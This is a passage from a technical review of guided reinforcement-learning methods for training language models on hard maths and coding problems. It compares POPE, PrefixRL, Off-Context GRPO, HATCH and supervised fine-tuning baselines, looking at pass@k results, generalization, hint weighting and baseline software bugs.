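Guidance had a larger effect on the number of problems that the model could solve at all. The pass@16 scores of 7.4%, 32.9% and 42.5% correspond to about 19, 84 and 109 of the 256 problems. The difference of 25 problems between the last two scores is a little over two standard errors if we treat them as independent samples. That calculation ignores differences between training runs, and the published table has no error bars.

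The largest gap appears with 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, where pass@1 is 2.2% after training without guidance and 14.0% after training with it. The gap in pass@16 is proportionally much smaller, at 25.1% against 36.4%. The model trained without guidance could therefore still solve a quarter of the hard problems within 16 attempts, but it solved them rarely. Dividing pass@1 by pass@16 gives a rough success rate on the problems a model can solve at all, which is 9% without guidance and 38% with it. In this mixture, guidance seems to have increased how often the model solved those problems more than how many problems it could solve.

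Some of that gain may come from extra practice on hard problems rather than from the prefixes. If Qu and colleagues added the guided copies to the mixture, hard problems made up 34% of the prompts in the guided run and 20% in the other. A baseline with two copies of each hard problem, both without prefixes, would show how much the extra practice contributed.

On the exams, the guided model scored higher in all twelve comparisons. Its advantage was usually larger on HMMT than on AIME, which would make sense if practice on hard problems helps most on a harder exam. With 1,000 easy problems, AIME pass@1 hardly differed, while the guided model's HMMT pass@1 was 3.4 points higher and its pass@16 was 10.3 points higher. Each exam has about 30 problems, so 10 points is about three problems. The guided model's consistent advantage is more convincing than any single difference, although scores for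 the same model are not independent.

Only the exam results in the table measure performance on unseen problems. Higher scores on the hard set could come from a better method of solving such problems or from better knowledge of these 256.

### PrefixRL at equal compute

Setlur and colleagues accounted for compute more carefully. They measured accuracy on the 1,000 plain training problems after equal amounts of compute, including the search that had produced PrefixRL's solutions. With Llama-3.1-8B, PrefixRL finished 45 percentage points above the strongest alternative, which fine-tuned the model on the same solutions before reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-4B, it finished 30 points ahead. They describe the Llama result as more than a threefold increase, so the alternative must have ended at roughly 20% or lower. PrefixRL needed about half as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

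The alternatives also included importance-weighted training, LUFFY, and ordinary reinforcement learning with up to 64 attempts per problem. The strongest alternative trained stably, so a collapse in training doesn't explain the gap.

Pass@32 on the training problems kept rising with PrefixRL, while it mostly leveled off with the alternatives. The model was therefore learning to solve additional problems as well as becoming more reliable on those it could already solve. Many problems that had earlier taken a long search now took only a few attempts.

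This benefit is much larger than POPE's 2 points of pass@1 on its hard set. Nobody has isolated the cause of the difference, and the two experiments used different problems, sources of solutions, prefix lengths and mixtures.

Setlur and colleagues tested the model on unseen problems from AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems with short answers from which they used 200. They report gains of more than 10 points over the baselines for values of $k$ up to 64. The IMO-AnswerBench problems resemble the training problems, so this comes close to a test on unseen problems of matched difficulty. But problems of similar origin may still differ in difficulty, and Llama may already have been able to solve some of these before training.

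Setlur and colleagues report that PrefixRL improved Llama's pass@1 from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT, but they don't name the model that had the lower scores. They also report that the AIME gap generally widens with $k$, to 18 points at $k=8$ and 28 at $k=64$. The 23-point difference at $k=1$ doesn't fit that pattern, so 38.2% is probably the starting model's score. Their compute-matched comparison with the strongest fine-tuning baseline gives a gain of 12 points on AIME, which is a better estimate of the benefit of using the solutions as prefixes.

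Prefixes from Qwen3-4B worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own prefixes, both on the training problems and on AIME. In separate runs that trained only on prefixed problems, Llama improved less reliably on problems without prefixes when the prefixes came from Qwen. This is a reason to also include the problems without prefixes in training when another model supplies the solutions.

### Off-Context GRPO with repeated runs

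Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each method and reran POPE, PrefixRL and BREAD in their own set-up. The table gives the average of the three runs in percent. "Fixed" means they chose the guidance before training, and "adaptive" means they chose it whenever the current model failed. The AIME column covers exams from 1983 to 2026. All columns except the second show pass@1.

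| Training | 595 hard training problems | The same, pass@16 | AIME | Gaokao2023 | Omni-MATH | Average of the three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.7 | 4.7 | 16.8 | 44.2 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.0 | 7.0 | 17.5 | 44.0 | 22.0 | 27.8 |
| PrefixRL, rerun | 4.0 | 11.8 | 18.6 | 43.9 | 22.6 | 28.4 |
| POPE, rerun | 6.8 | 13.2 | 18.7 | 48.9 | 23.2 | 30.3 |
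| BREAD, rerun | 5.7 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 46.0 | 23.3 | 29.5 |
| Off-Context GRPO, adaptive | 2.5 | 10.0 | 18.0 | 50.5 | 23.9 | 30.8 |
| Off-Context GRPO, fixed | 6.2 | 14.8 | 19.1 | 51.6 | 24.3 | 31.7 |

All five guided methods solved more of the plain training problems than ordinary GRPO, which supports POPE and PrefixRL with a different set of experiments. But even the method with the best pass@16 left 85% of the problems unsolved after 16 attempts.

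Fixed Off-Context GRPO scored an average of 3.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO across the benchmarks. It gained 7.6 points on Gaokao2023, 2.3 on Omni-MATH and 1.6 on AIME, so two thirds of the improvement came from Gaokao2023. The gain there is large relative to the spread between runs. The method's 1.4-point lead over the POPE rerun is less certain, because most of it also comes from Gaokao2023, where the two methods differ by 2.7 points and their standard deviations are 2.1 and 2.3.

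The pass@16 results on the benchmarks are weaker. The average was 51.4%, compared with 49.6% for ordinary GRPO, but the Omni-MATH score was lower, at 44.3% compared with 45.9%. On new problems, the model mostly became more likely to solve in one attempt what it could already solve in several. Some of the test problems may not be entirely new, because the MATH data set includes problems from old AIME exams. Overlap would help every method that trained on those problems, so it can't easily explain the differences between the methods.

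Ordinary GRPO did far worse on its training problems in the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues than in those by Qu and colleagues, probably in part because training was short. Each problem got only 64 unguided attempts, 16 in each of four passes, which would produce an average of 0.45 successes at the starting success rate of 0.7%. The runs with fixed guidance made the same number of passes over a set that also contained a guided copy of each problem, so they may have had about twice as many attempts in total. Agrawal and colleagues also trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model, and left the original weights unchanged. Longer training without guidance might have closed part of the gap.

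On smaller models, the ranking of methods depended heavily on the test problems. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the POPE rerun solved the training problems in 6.1% of attempts and fixed Off-Context GRPO in only 1.3%, but fixed Off-Context GRPO scored higher on the benchmarks, 25.2% to 24.0%. With the 1.5B model, Off-Context GRPO averaged 19.4%, ordinary GRPO 17.6% and the PrefixRL rerun 16.4%, below the starting model's 17.2%. Agrawal and colleagues ran each of these only once, so the small differences may not appear in repeat runs.

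### NuRL, QuestA and very large k

If guidance lets a model solve problems that were out of its reach, the trained model should still outperform the starting model when both get many attempts. Chen, Peng and colleagues tested this for NuRL, which trains a model with hints that it derives from the correct answer. Ordinary GRPO left pass@1024 at the starting model's level, while NuRL raised it. QuestA, which Li, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains with partial solutions. It improved both pass@1 and pass@k, especially on problems where ordinary reinforcement learning made little progress.

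Both results are evidence against the view that guided training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. They also contrast with Yue and colleagues' finding that base models overtake their trained versions at large $k$.

At such large values of $k$, though, lucky guesses become a serious problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts. Its pass@1024 would be

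$$1-0.999^{1024}\approx 0.64.$$

The starting model can guess too, so the comparison still has some value. But training can change how varied the guesses are, and a model that spreads its guesses over more numbers will hit the right answer more often. Someone therefore has to read the reasoning before counting a success at $k=1024$ as a newly solved problem. Lucky guesses are less likely to affect the results at moderate values of $k$, such as 16 or 32.

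### How far learning from one problem carries

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested memorization directly in *The Generalization Spectrum*, and their results are the strongest evidence in this section against guided training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 competitive programming problems, where a program passes only if it gives the right output on every test case. For each problem, they prepared a series of tests that were increasingly different from it.

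| Test | Relation to the training problem |
|---|---|
| Training problem | The original, with a solution in Python |
| New language | The same problem, with a solution in C++ |
| New story | A different story with the same input format, solution method and test cases |
| Same family | A different problem from the same broad family of algorithms |
| Unrelated | A recent problem from the same source, chosen at random |

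In one example, the original problem has a video game character crossing a maze whose cells turn to lava and back. The new version has a maintenance trolley on two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen. A program that solves one also solves the other, but a model that has only memorized the original wording won't recognize the new version.

Even with ordinary GRPO, much of what the model learned applied only to the original wording of the training problems. After 290 steps, its accuracy on those problems had risen from 26% to 80%. On the same problems with a new story, it had risen from 29% to 49%, and on unrelated problems from 22% to 37%. More than half of the gain disappeared when only the story changed. POPE and PrefixRL used different problems, but a similar loss there would make their results on plain training problems much less impressive.

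Zhang and colleagues then added hints to the training prompts, either pseudocode (an informal outline of the program) or a short statement of the key idea. They compared the models when each had reached about 60% on the training problems, always testing without hints. Ordinary GRPO took 170 steps to reach that level, and the hinted runs took 60 and 70. The table also includes other checkpoints from the same experiments. Its scores are percentages based on eight attempts per problem.

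| Training | Steps | Training problem | New language | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 60 | 41 | 34 | 32 | 24 | 29 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 120 | 51 | 46 | 37 | 33 | 30 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 170 | 60 | 54 | 38 | 33 | 35 |
| GRPO with pseudocode | 70 | 60 | 57 | 38 | 23 | 27 |
| GRPO with the key idea | 60 | 60 | 56 | 35 | 22 | 29 |
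| GRPO with the key idea | 110 | 70 | 63 | 42 | 21 | 30 |

When they scored 60% on the training problems, the hinted models did about as well as models trained with ordinary GRPO on the same problems in a new language or with a new story. They scored 10 or 11 points lower than the GRPO models on other problems from the same family, and 6 to 8 points lower on unrelated problems. Both hinted models scored slightly below the starting model on the other same-family problems, so they had learned nothing that helped there.

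Zhang and colleagues suggest that a hint makes correct solutions easier to find but makes what the model learns more specific to the hinted problem. The checkpoints are also consistent with another explanation, that broader skills depend on the amount of training and the hinted models had less of it. After 60 steps, the model trained with the key idea matched ordinary GRPO on unrelated problems, was within 2 points of it on problems from the same family, and was 19 points ahead on the training problems. In this comparison, hints barely reduced performance on problems outside the training set.

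Results from longer training partly support their explanation. After 110 training steps with the key idea as a hint, the model's accuracy on unrelated problems was 30%, the same as with ordinary GRPO after 120 steps. But on problems from the same family as the training problems, its accuracy was 21%, against 33% for ordinary GRPO. The extra training had raised the hinted model's score on its training problems to 70% but had not improved its score on related ones.

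Each column is based on 64 problems, so the standard error of a single score near 30% is up to 6 points. The same-family gap is less likely to be due to chance because it appeared with both kinds of hint and at several checkpoints, although checkpoints from one run aren't independent.

Zhang and colleagues tested hints on problems that the starting model solved at least once in eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO could learn from these problems without help, whereas guidance is meant for problems where it cannot. The study also trained on problems that the model had failed in all of 32 attempts, but there it compared ordinary reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and did not test hints. For a problem that the model would otherwise never solve, learning that transfers narrowly may still be better than no learning. The result is a good reason to avoid hints on problems that the model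 can already solve sometimes.

### What each study supports

The main results for POPE, PrefixRL and Off-Context GRPO do not include the split described at the start of this section, which contains unseen problems that the starting model failed as often as the training problems. The table therefore lists the strongest conclusion each study supports.

| Study | Problems in the test | Attempts ($k$) | Runs and compute | What "solves it unaided" can mean |
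|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, by Qu and colleagues | Hard training problems, two unseen exams | 1, 16 and 32 | No error bars, and no compute-matched comparison in the main table | More training problems solved within 16 attempts than with ordinary training, and small gains on the exams |
| PrefixRL, by Setlur and colleagues | Hard training problems, three unseen benchmarks | 1 to 64 | Equal compute, including the search for solutions | Many training problems solved after 512 earlier failures, and better results on unseen competition problems |
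| Off-Context GRPO, by Agrawal and colleagues | Hard training problems, three benchmarks | 1 and 16 | Three seeds for the 7B model and one for smaller models, matched by passes through the data | A few more training problems solved, and more reliable answers to mostly easier problems |
| NuRL, by Chen, Peng and colleagues | Benchmarks | Up to 1,024 | Comparison with ordinary GRPO | More benchmark problems with at least one correct answer, some possibly by luck |
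| QuestA, by Li, Lu and colleagues | Benchmarks | 1 and higher | Comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning | More benchmark problems solved, in one attempt and in several |
| *The Generalization Spectrum*, by Zhang and colleagues | 64 training problems, 256 variants and new problems | 1 | Equal accuracy on the training problems, with eight attempts per test problem | Training problems and close variants solved sooner, with less benefit for other problems |

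## Why training with guidance can help without it, and when it fails

POPE and PrefixRL never update the model on the prefix, yet training helps the model solve more problems even when it has to write the opening itself. A policy that worked as a lookup table, with a separate row of next-token probabilities for every possible preceding text, would not improve this way. Training on continuations would change only the rows for texts that begin with the problem and the prefix, leaving the rows used to start the problem without a prefix unchanged.

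Such a policy would still benefit if it wrote the same prefix unaided, but that almost never happens. If the prefix has 500 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.8, it writes the whole prefix about once in $10^{48}$ attempts. The gains without guidance must therefore depend on something a lookup table lacks.

### Learning to finish before learning to start

Qu and colleagues explain the gains with a process they call stitching. The model can reach the answer from some intermediate points in a solution through ordinary sampling. At first it has never earned a reward from any of these points, so it has no evidence of which they are. A prefix starts the model at one of them, where a few attempts succeed, and training then makes it better at finishing from there. After that, an unguided attempt only has to reach a similar point to earn a reward, which lets ordinary reinforcement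 learning strengthen the steps that led to that point.

Suppose that 0.5% of the model's unguided attempts reach the key idea, and that 5% of those go on to finish correctly. The model then solves the problem once in 4,000 attempts. If guided training raises the finishing rate to 80%, it succeeds once in 250 attempts, even though it reaches the idea no more often than before. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success rises from 0.2% to 3%. To improve further, the model must reach the idea more often. POPE's training mixture also includes each problem without guidance, and training on these copies can teach the model to do so once some attempts succeed.

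This example treats different wordings of the same idea as the same point. Qu and colleagues justify this by defining a point as the model's internal representation of the text (the numbers the model computes from it) rather than the exact tokens. If two partial arguments produce similar representations, an update that helps the model continue one should help it continue the other.

POPE also suggests that backtracking increases the overlap between guided and unguided attempts. Models that write long solutions often check earlier steps or start again. When the model does this in a guided attempt, it returns to a point near the beginning of the problem in an attempt that may earn a reward. This would explain why POPE works with one fixed prefix per problem, even though the theory of learning from intermediate points normally calls for many.

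One experiment gives some support to the idea of overlap. It paired a hard problem with a similar easy problem, a dissimilar easy problem, or a guided copy of itself. All three companions had about the same starting success rate, but only the guided copy clearly sped up learning on the hard problem. An easy source of reward is therefore not enough, and it seems to matter that the reward comes from the same problem. However, the experiment used only one hard problem and did not measure internal representations.

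### Forbidding the model to restate the prefix

If transfer depends on the model returning to earlier steps, preventing it from doing so should weaken transfer. Qu and colleagues tested this with the changed instruction from the last section, which told the model not to restate or refer to the partial solution.

As predicted, success was higher on the guided problems and pass@32 was lower on the plain ones. This combination is hard to explain if the new instruction simply made training worse.

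The test does not isolate overlap between internal representations, though. When a model restates a prefix in its continuation, the update includes the restatement because the model generated it. A successful attempt therefore directly trains the model to write the ideas in the prefix, even though the prefix is masked. Forbidding restatement removes this direct training along with the backtracking. To separate the two, a trainer could allow restatements but mask them in the update. If unguided success fell as much as it did under the new instruction, direct training would explain most of the effect.

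The two instructions may also have produced different amounts of learning signal. Guided problems became easier under the new instruction, so more groups may have contained only correct attempts, and such groups provide no signal. Qu and colleagues did not report how often the model backtracked under either instruction.

They also compared solutions to one plain problem, which was to find the smallest upper bound on a cyclic sum of fractions. Its prefix begins to build an extreme case from a geometric sequence. The model trained with the usual instruction also tried extreme cases, by making later terms very small, but did not use the geometric sequence. The other model's approach had little in common with the prefix. One example can't establish a pattern, but it illustrates how an idea could transfer without its exact wording.

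Transfer does not always seem to require long backtracking. In the rerun by Agrawal and colleagues, POPE also helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a specialized reasoning model and does not routinely write long chains of checks and restarts. Stitching through the plain copies of the problems could explain its improvement.

### Back-generalization through shared parameters

Setlur and colleagues argue that stitching is only part of the explanation. In some of their experiments, they trained only on problems with prefixes, so no update rewarded the model for starting a plain problem well. Success on plain problems rose anyway, an effect they call back-generalization. They attribute it to shared parameters. The same weights produce both guided and plain solutions, so an update that improves how the model continues from a prefix also changes how it starts a plain problem.

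To see what transferred, they trained on prefixes of a single solution to one hard problem, then did the same with a second problem. They chose a keyword that indicated a strategy and counted how often it appeared in the prefixes, in the model's continuations, and early in its attempts at the problem without a prefix. For one problem, more than 90% of the prefixed prompts lacked the keyword, but its frequency in the continuations and in the attempts without a prefix still rose and fell together during training.

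For the other problem, the prefixes suggested a strategy that training did not favor. More than half of the prefixed prompts mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result about networks, and at first close to 90% of the continuations did too. During training, that share fell steadily, while mentions of "Dirichlet Theorem" rose from under 2% of continuations. Both changes also appeared when the model attempted the problem without a prefix, so it was not simply learning to repeat the prefix.

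Setlur and colleagues describe this as discovering new strategies, but the model already mentioned the second theorem occasionally. The result is better evidence that training can strengthen a rare approach than that it can create a new one. The theorem whose mentions declined came from a correct solution, and the decline is the main evidence that it was a poor strategy. Counting theorem names is also a crude way to identify a strategy, since a model can mention a theorem without using it.

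These results are consistent with POPE's if a prefix helps mainly by giving the model a starting point from which it can earn rewards. Training then strengthens whichever approach succeeds from there, which may be the one in the prefix or a different one.

### A solved problem as the prefix

Setlur and colleagues also replaced the prefix with a different problem and its full solution. This let them vary how closely the guidance was related to the problem that the model had to solve. They used three problems:

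- The league problem has 30 teams in divisions of 16 and 14, and each team has played everyone in its own division. It asks for the smallest total number of games per team that cross-division games can make equal for all.
- The friendship problem has 300 people, each with fewer than $k$ friends. It asks for the smallest $k$ for which it may be impossible to add friendships until everyone has exactly $k$.
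- The sphere problem is about the curve produced by projecting a sphere onto a plane.

The first two problems are about whether one can add links to a network until every member has the same number of links, while the third does not involve networks. After 100 training steps, the model attempted the league and friendship problems separately, with no solved problem in the prompt.

| Training | League problem, pass@4 | Friendship problem, pass@4 |
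|---|---|---|
| League problem alone | 18% | Limited improvement |
| League problem, with the solved friendship problem in the prompt | 63% | 60% |

The model improved as much on the friendship problem, which it never had to solve in training, as on the league problem. The same happened when the two problems swapped roles. When Setlur and colleagues paired unrelated problems, the model did about as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning, so a longer prompt does not explain the gains.

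It is unclear how hard these problems were for the starting model. The main text reports a pass@32 below 1%, but an appendix lists pass@16 values between 0.063 and 0.119. If these are fractions, the model would have solved each problem within 16 attempts at least 6% of the time. Even then, its pass@4 would have started at only a few percent, so the rise to 60% would still be large.

Memorization is a more serious concern, because every training prompt contained the solution to the friendship problem. Setlur and colleagues found that training hardly raised the probability of the model writing that solution, and that the model was more likely to write a different correct one. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but the model could have memorized the final answer, 151, without the rest of the solution becoming more probable. A variant with 500 people instead of 300 would test whether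 it had learned the method.

The guided run also has more information, since ordinary training includes no solved network problems. The comparison therefore shows that relevant guidance can be valuable, but it is weaker evidence that back-generalization beats ordinary transfer between problems.

### When the guided starting point is too far away

Both explanations imply that guidance will transfer poorly if it takes the model to a point unlike anything in its own attempts. This fits the slow transfer from very long prefixes in PrefixRL. Transfer was weaker still when Llama trained only on long prefixes written by Qwen, with limited gains even after 800 steps. Using a wider range of prefix lengths worked better in both cases.

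A hint that gives away the answer is an extreme case, as in the runs where Phan and colleagues kept the full solution visible to the model. HiLL's reliance penalty is one attempt to avoid such hints.

### When hinted attempts dominate the update

A good hint can also become harmful if training relies on it for too long. *Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem hinted reward shift. The learning signal concentrates on solving problems with hints, and the model doesn't improve as much at solving them without hints.

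Their method, HATCH, illustrates how this can happen. When all eight plain attempts at a problem fail, the model reads a reference solution, writes four hints and makes eight attempts with each. The hint stays in context during the update. If all plain attempts fail on half of a batch of 128 problems, the batch has 256 hinted groups but at most 64 plain groups with any learning signal.

The researchers measured the shift while training Qwen3-8B. Throughout training, the average size of the advantages was at least as large for hinted attempts as for plain ones. The gradients from the two kinds of attempt were often nearly at right angles, so a small step along one would barely improve the other objective. With several hints per failed problem, accuracy without hints rose faster at first but later declined, while with one hint it rose more slowly and kept improving.

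The decline is the strongest of these findings. The right angle between the two gradients is weaker evidence, because two gradients from ordinary training can also be nearly perpendicular in a model with billions of parameters. The two gradients also seem to come from different problems, since the method gives hints only when every attempt without them has failed. Comparing this angle with the angle between gradients from two batches of problems without hints would show how much the hints contribute.

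Their remedy, hint annealing, reduces the weight of hinted attempts as plain attempts begin to provide a signal. Let $n$ be the share of plain groups in which every attempt fails and $m$ the share with both successes and failures, each smoothed over recent steps. HATCH multiplies the advantages of hinted attempts by

$$\beta=\min\!\left(1,\ \kappa\left(\frac{n}{n+m}\right)^{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the overall strength and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. Among the values tested, $\gamma=5$ worked best. The table shows the weights for that value, taking $\kappa=1$ for simplicity.

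| Plain groups with no success | Mixed plain groups | Weight of hinted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.55 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.24 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.03 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.33 |

The last row shows that the weight can rise again if the model masters most of the mixed problems, because they become groups with only successes and no longer count. The weight is also the same for every problem in a batch, so a problem that the model still never solves may lose its help because the model has improved on others.

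The next table gives average accuracy without hints on nine mathematics benchmarks. The variants of HATCH differ only in how they weight hinted attempts.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 47.6% |
| HATCH, fixed weight | 45.0% |
| HATCH, weight falling linearly | 48.3% |
| HATCH, weight falling exponentially in stages | 51.3% |
| HATCH, weight set by the formula | 53.8% |

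With a fixed weight, the extra hinted training left the model 2.6 points worse than ordinary GRPO. A method with hints can therefore do worse than ordinary training, although Setlur and colleagues suggest that an uninformative prefix is at worst no better. With annealing, several hints per problem became an advantage. By step 220, runs that kept two or four hints reached about 51%, compared with about 44% for a run that kept one.

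The main results average three training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points, and the researchers chose checkpoints on a separate validation set. The gap between fixed and adjustable weights is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even if each variant ran only once. But the model trained on 9,800 problems sampled from NuminaMath, rather than on problems it had failed hundreds of times. On problems that hard, plain attempts may take much longer to provide a signal, and reducing the weight on a fixed schedule could remove the hints too early.

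Full-weight hints don't always cause harm. HiLL, which trains on only one hint per problem, scored 49.4% in the *Teach to Learn* comparison, so the amount of hinted text may determine whether the shift becomes a problem.

HATCH also trains the model to write better hints, which creates a second possible conflict. The gradient for writing hints often points partly against the gradient for solving problems, so HATCH removes only the opposing part of the hint-writing gradient. If the solving gradient is $(1,0)$ and the hint-writing gradient is $(-0.3,0.4)$, the update keeps $(0,0.4)$ from the hint-writing gradient. Without this correction, accuracy fell to 51.9%, so the correction matters less than the weighting.

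### When the model lacks the knowledge

Qu and colleagues expect guidance to fail on problems that require knowledge the model does not have. Suppose a prefix contains a theorem the model has never learned. The model may understand it well enough to finish the proof, and training can improve that skill. But at test time the model has to recall the theorem without the prefix, and neither masked updates nor getting better at finishing proofs will necessarily teach it to do that.

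For such problems, they suggest that the trainer may have to train the model directly on text derived from the solution, even though this risks memorization and unstable training. They leave open how to construct this text and propose methods from off-policy reinforcement learning as a starting point. The evidence from PrefixRL doesn't rule out their concern, because the strategy that became more common during training already appeared in a small share of the attempts.

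To check whether a model is missing a theorem it needs for a problem, a trainer can ask it to state the theorem and apply it elsewhere. If it can do both, it has probably learned the theorem but doesn't use it unprompted, and guidance may change that. If it can apply the theorem only when the prompt quotes it, more practice at finishing solutions is unlikely to be enough.

### Diagnosing a run

To detect these failures, a trainer needs separate curves for guided and plain problems, and should occasionally read some plain solutions. Several causes can produce the same symptom, so changing one thing at a time is best.

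| Symptom | Likely cause | Change to try | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided reward rises while unguided success stays flat | The prefixes are so long that the model practices only the end of the solution | Include shorter prefixes, and add plain copies of the problems | Setlur and colleagues found slower transfer from very long prefixes. Adding plain copies as a cure is an inference. |
| The same, with a prompt that forbids restating the prefix | The model gets no practice at earlier steps | Let the model restate and check the partial solution | Qu and colleagues' comparison of two instructions |
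| Unguided accuracy rises early and then falls, while hinted groups still have large advantages | Hinted attempts dominate the update | Reduce their weight as more plain groups become mixed | The weighting experiments in *Teach to Learn* |
| Entropy is very low from the start of reinforcement learning | Earlier fine-tuning on a small set of solutions narrowed the model's choices | Start from the model before fine-tuning, and use the solutions as masked prefixes | In Setlur and colleagues' runs, entropy fell as low as 0.01 after fine-tuning, while PrefixRL preserved most of it. |
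| Answers refer to a hint that is not in the prompt | The trainer removed the hint from the update but kept sentences that mention it | Discard those attempts, or forbid references to "the hint" while still allowing the model to derive its content | Inference |
| The model fails even with most of the solution, or can't state a theorem that the solution needs | It can't follow the solution, or lacks the knowledge | Fill in the missing steps or teach the theorem separately, then test the problem again | Inference, in line with Qu and colleagues' proposal for problems that need new knowledge |

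## Comparing guided training with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

When full expert traces are available, a trainer can fine-tune the model on them and then run ordinary reinforcement learning on the problems alone. Anyone who has the data for LUFFY can do this, so LUFFY should beat this two-stage recipe as well as reinforcement learning that never uses the traces.

Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is close to standard practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes how DeepSeek-R1's developers fine-tuned on a small set of curated long solutions, ran large-scale reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on the resulting model's best outputs, and ran reinforcement learning again. Qwen3's developers also started with long worked solutions before using reinforcement learning.

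Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning makes it less common for every attempt in a group to fail. If it raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 60%, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong attempts rises from 8% to 98%.

### Two bugs in the fine-tuning baselines

Several research teams reported that mixing expert text into reinforcement learning outperformed supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of this advantage to errors in the software used for the fine-tuning baselines.

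The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that reduces the memory needed for training. A batch of 64 long solutions is usually too large to process at once, so the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the weights. To save more memory, users can move the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, from the graphics cards to the computer's main memory. When they did, only the first micro-batch's gradient reached the optimizer. If each card split its share of the batch into eight micro-batches, seven eighths of the solutions had no effect on the weights.

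The error was easy to miss because nothing crashed and the model still learned. A September 2024 change to DeepSpeed introduced it, and it affects other tools that use the library, including OpenRLHF, which Yan and colleagues used for LUFFY's fine-tuning baseline.

OpenRLHF also averaged the loss incorrectly. It averaged within each mini-batch and then took the mean of those averages, instead of averaging over all solution tokens in the batch. If one mini-batch consists of one 1,000-token solution and another of one 7,000-token solution, each token of the short solution counts seven times as much as each token of the long one. This is harmless in pretraining, where trainers pack text into mini-batches of equal length, but worked solutions vary a lot in length.

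To measure the effect of each bug, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LUFFY's 46,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces three times with each version of the software. The averages in the table cover five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro.

| Fine-tuning software | AIME 2024 | Average of the six |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 25.8 | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 35.1 | 53.4 |
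| Both fixed | 34.9 | 54.0 |
| verl, a separate implementation | 33.6 | 53.8 |

The optimizer bug accounts for nearly all of the 5.7-point loss. There is little doubt that the bug is real, because the repaired software's results match those from verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, and DeepSpeed's developers have accepted the fix.

The optimizer bug lowered the fine-tuning scores but not the scores of LUFFY and the other mixed methods, which ran in verl. The bug also doesn't affect LUFFY's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning, because that comparison involves no fine-tuning.

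Poor settings can weaken a baseline as much as a bug can. Fu and colleagues' method, SRFT, combines a fine-tuning loss and a reinforcement-learning loss in every batch. Their fine-tuning baseline used a tenth of the learning rate in the table's runs and twice the batch size. Limozin and colleagues' reproduction of that baseline averaged 48.3, compared with 53.8 for the better-tuned run. SRFT leads the reproduction by 7.6 points but the better-tuned run by only 2.1.

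### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues then added 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning to the corrected fine-tuning and compared the result with five mixed methods. LUFFY, Prefix-RFT and SRFT combine expert text with the model's own attempts. ReLIFT alternates between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on problems that the model fails. For each problem, HPT fine-tunes on the trace if every attempt fails and uses GRPO otherwise. All methods started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used the same traces.

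| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three general benchmarks | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 52.2 | 52.4 | Three new runs |
| Fine-tuning, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 55.6 | 59.2 | Three new runs |
| Fine-tuning, then 500 steps | 57.0 | 59.9 | Three new runs |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | Original paper |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | One new run |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | One new run |
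| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | Original paper |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | Original paper |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | Original paper |

The new LUFFY result is weak evidence because it comes from a single run and is 3.8 points below the original in mathematics. Limozin and colleagues also corrected how LUFFY averages its loss, so the two versions differ. But the two-stage recipe still beats the original LUFFY score by 6.9 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across its own runs. Fine-tuning alone also beats LUFFY on the mathematics benchmarks.

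The result is less one-sided on the general benchmarks. After fine-tuning alone, the model scored 24.6% on GPQA, a science test with four choices per question, which is no better than guessing. Reinforcement learning raised this to 40.6%, so the second stage also improved results outside mathematics. SRFT scored 46.4% on GPQA and was slightly ahead on the other two tests. Its lead on GPQA accounts for about three quarters of its overall lead on the general benchmarks, but the version used here has only 198 questions, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

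The comparison has two limits as evidence about training on hard problems. First, its benchmarks mix problems of many difficulties, with no separate test on problems that the starting model failed in a large number of attempts. Second, all five mixed methods train on expert text, while POPE and PrefixRL mask it. The results are therefore evidence against adding expert text to the reinforcement-learning update, but provide little evidence about using it only as context.

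### A wider gap on Llama

Llama-3.1-8B was pretrained on less mathematics than the Qwen model, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning helped it far more than the mixed methods did. On five mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 33.9 after corrected fine-tuning and 43.7 after subsequent reinforcement learning. The best mixed method, HPT, averaged 21.5, and the new LUFFY run averaged 14.4.

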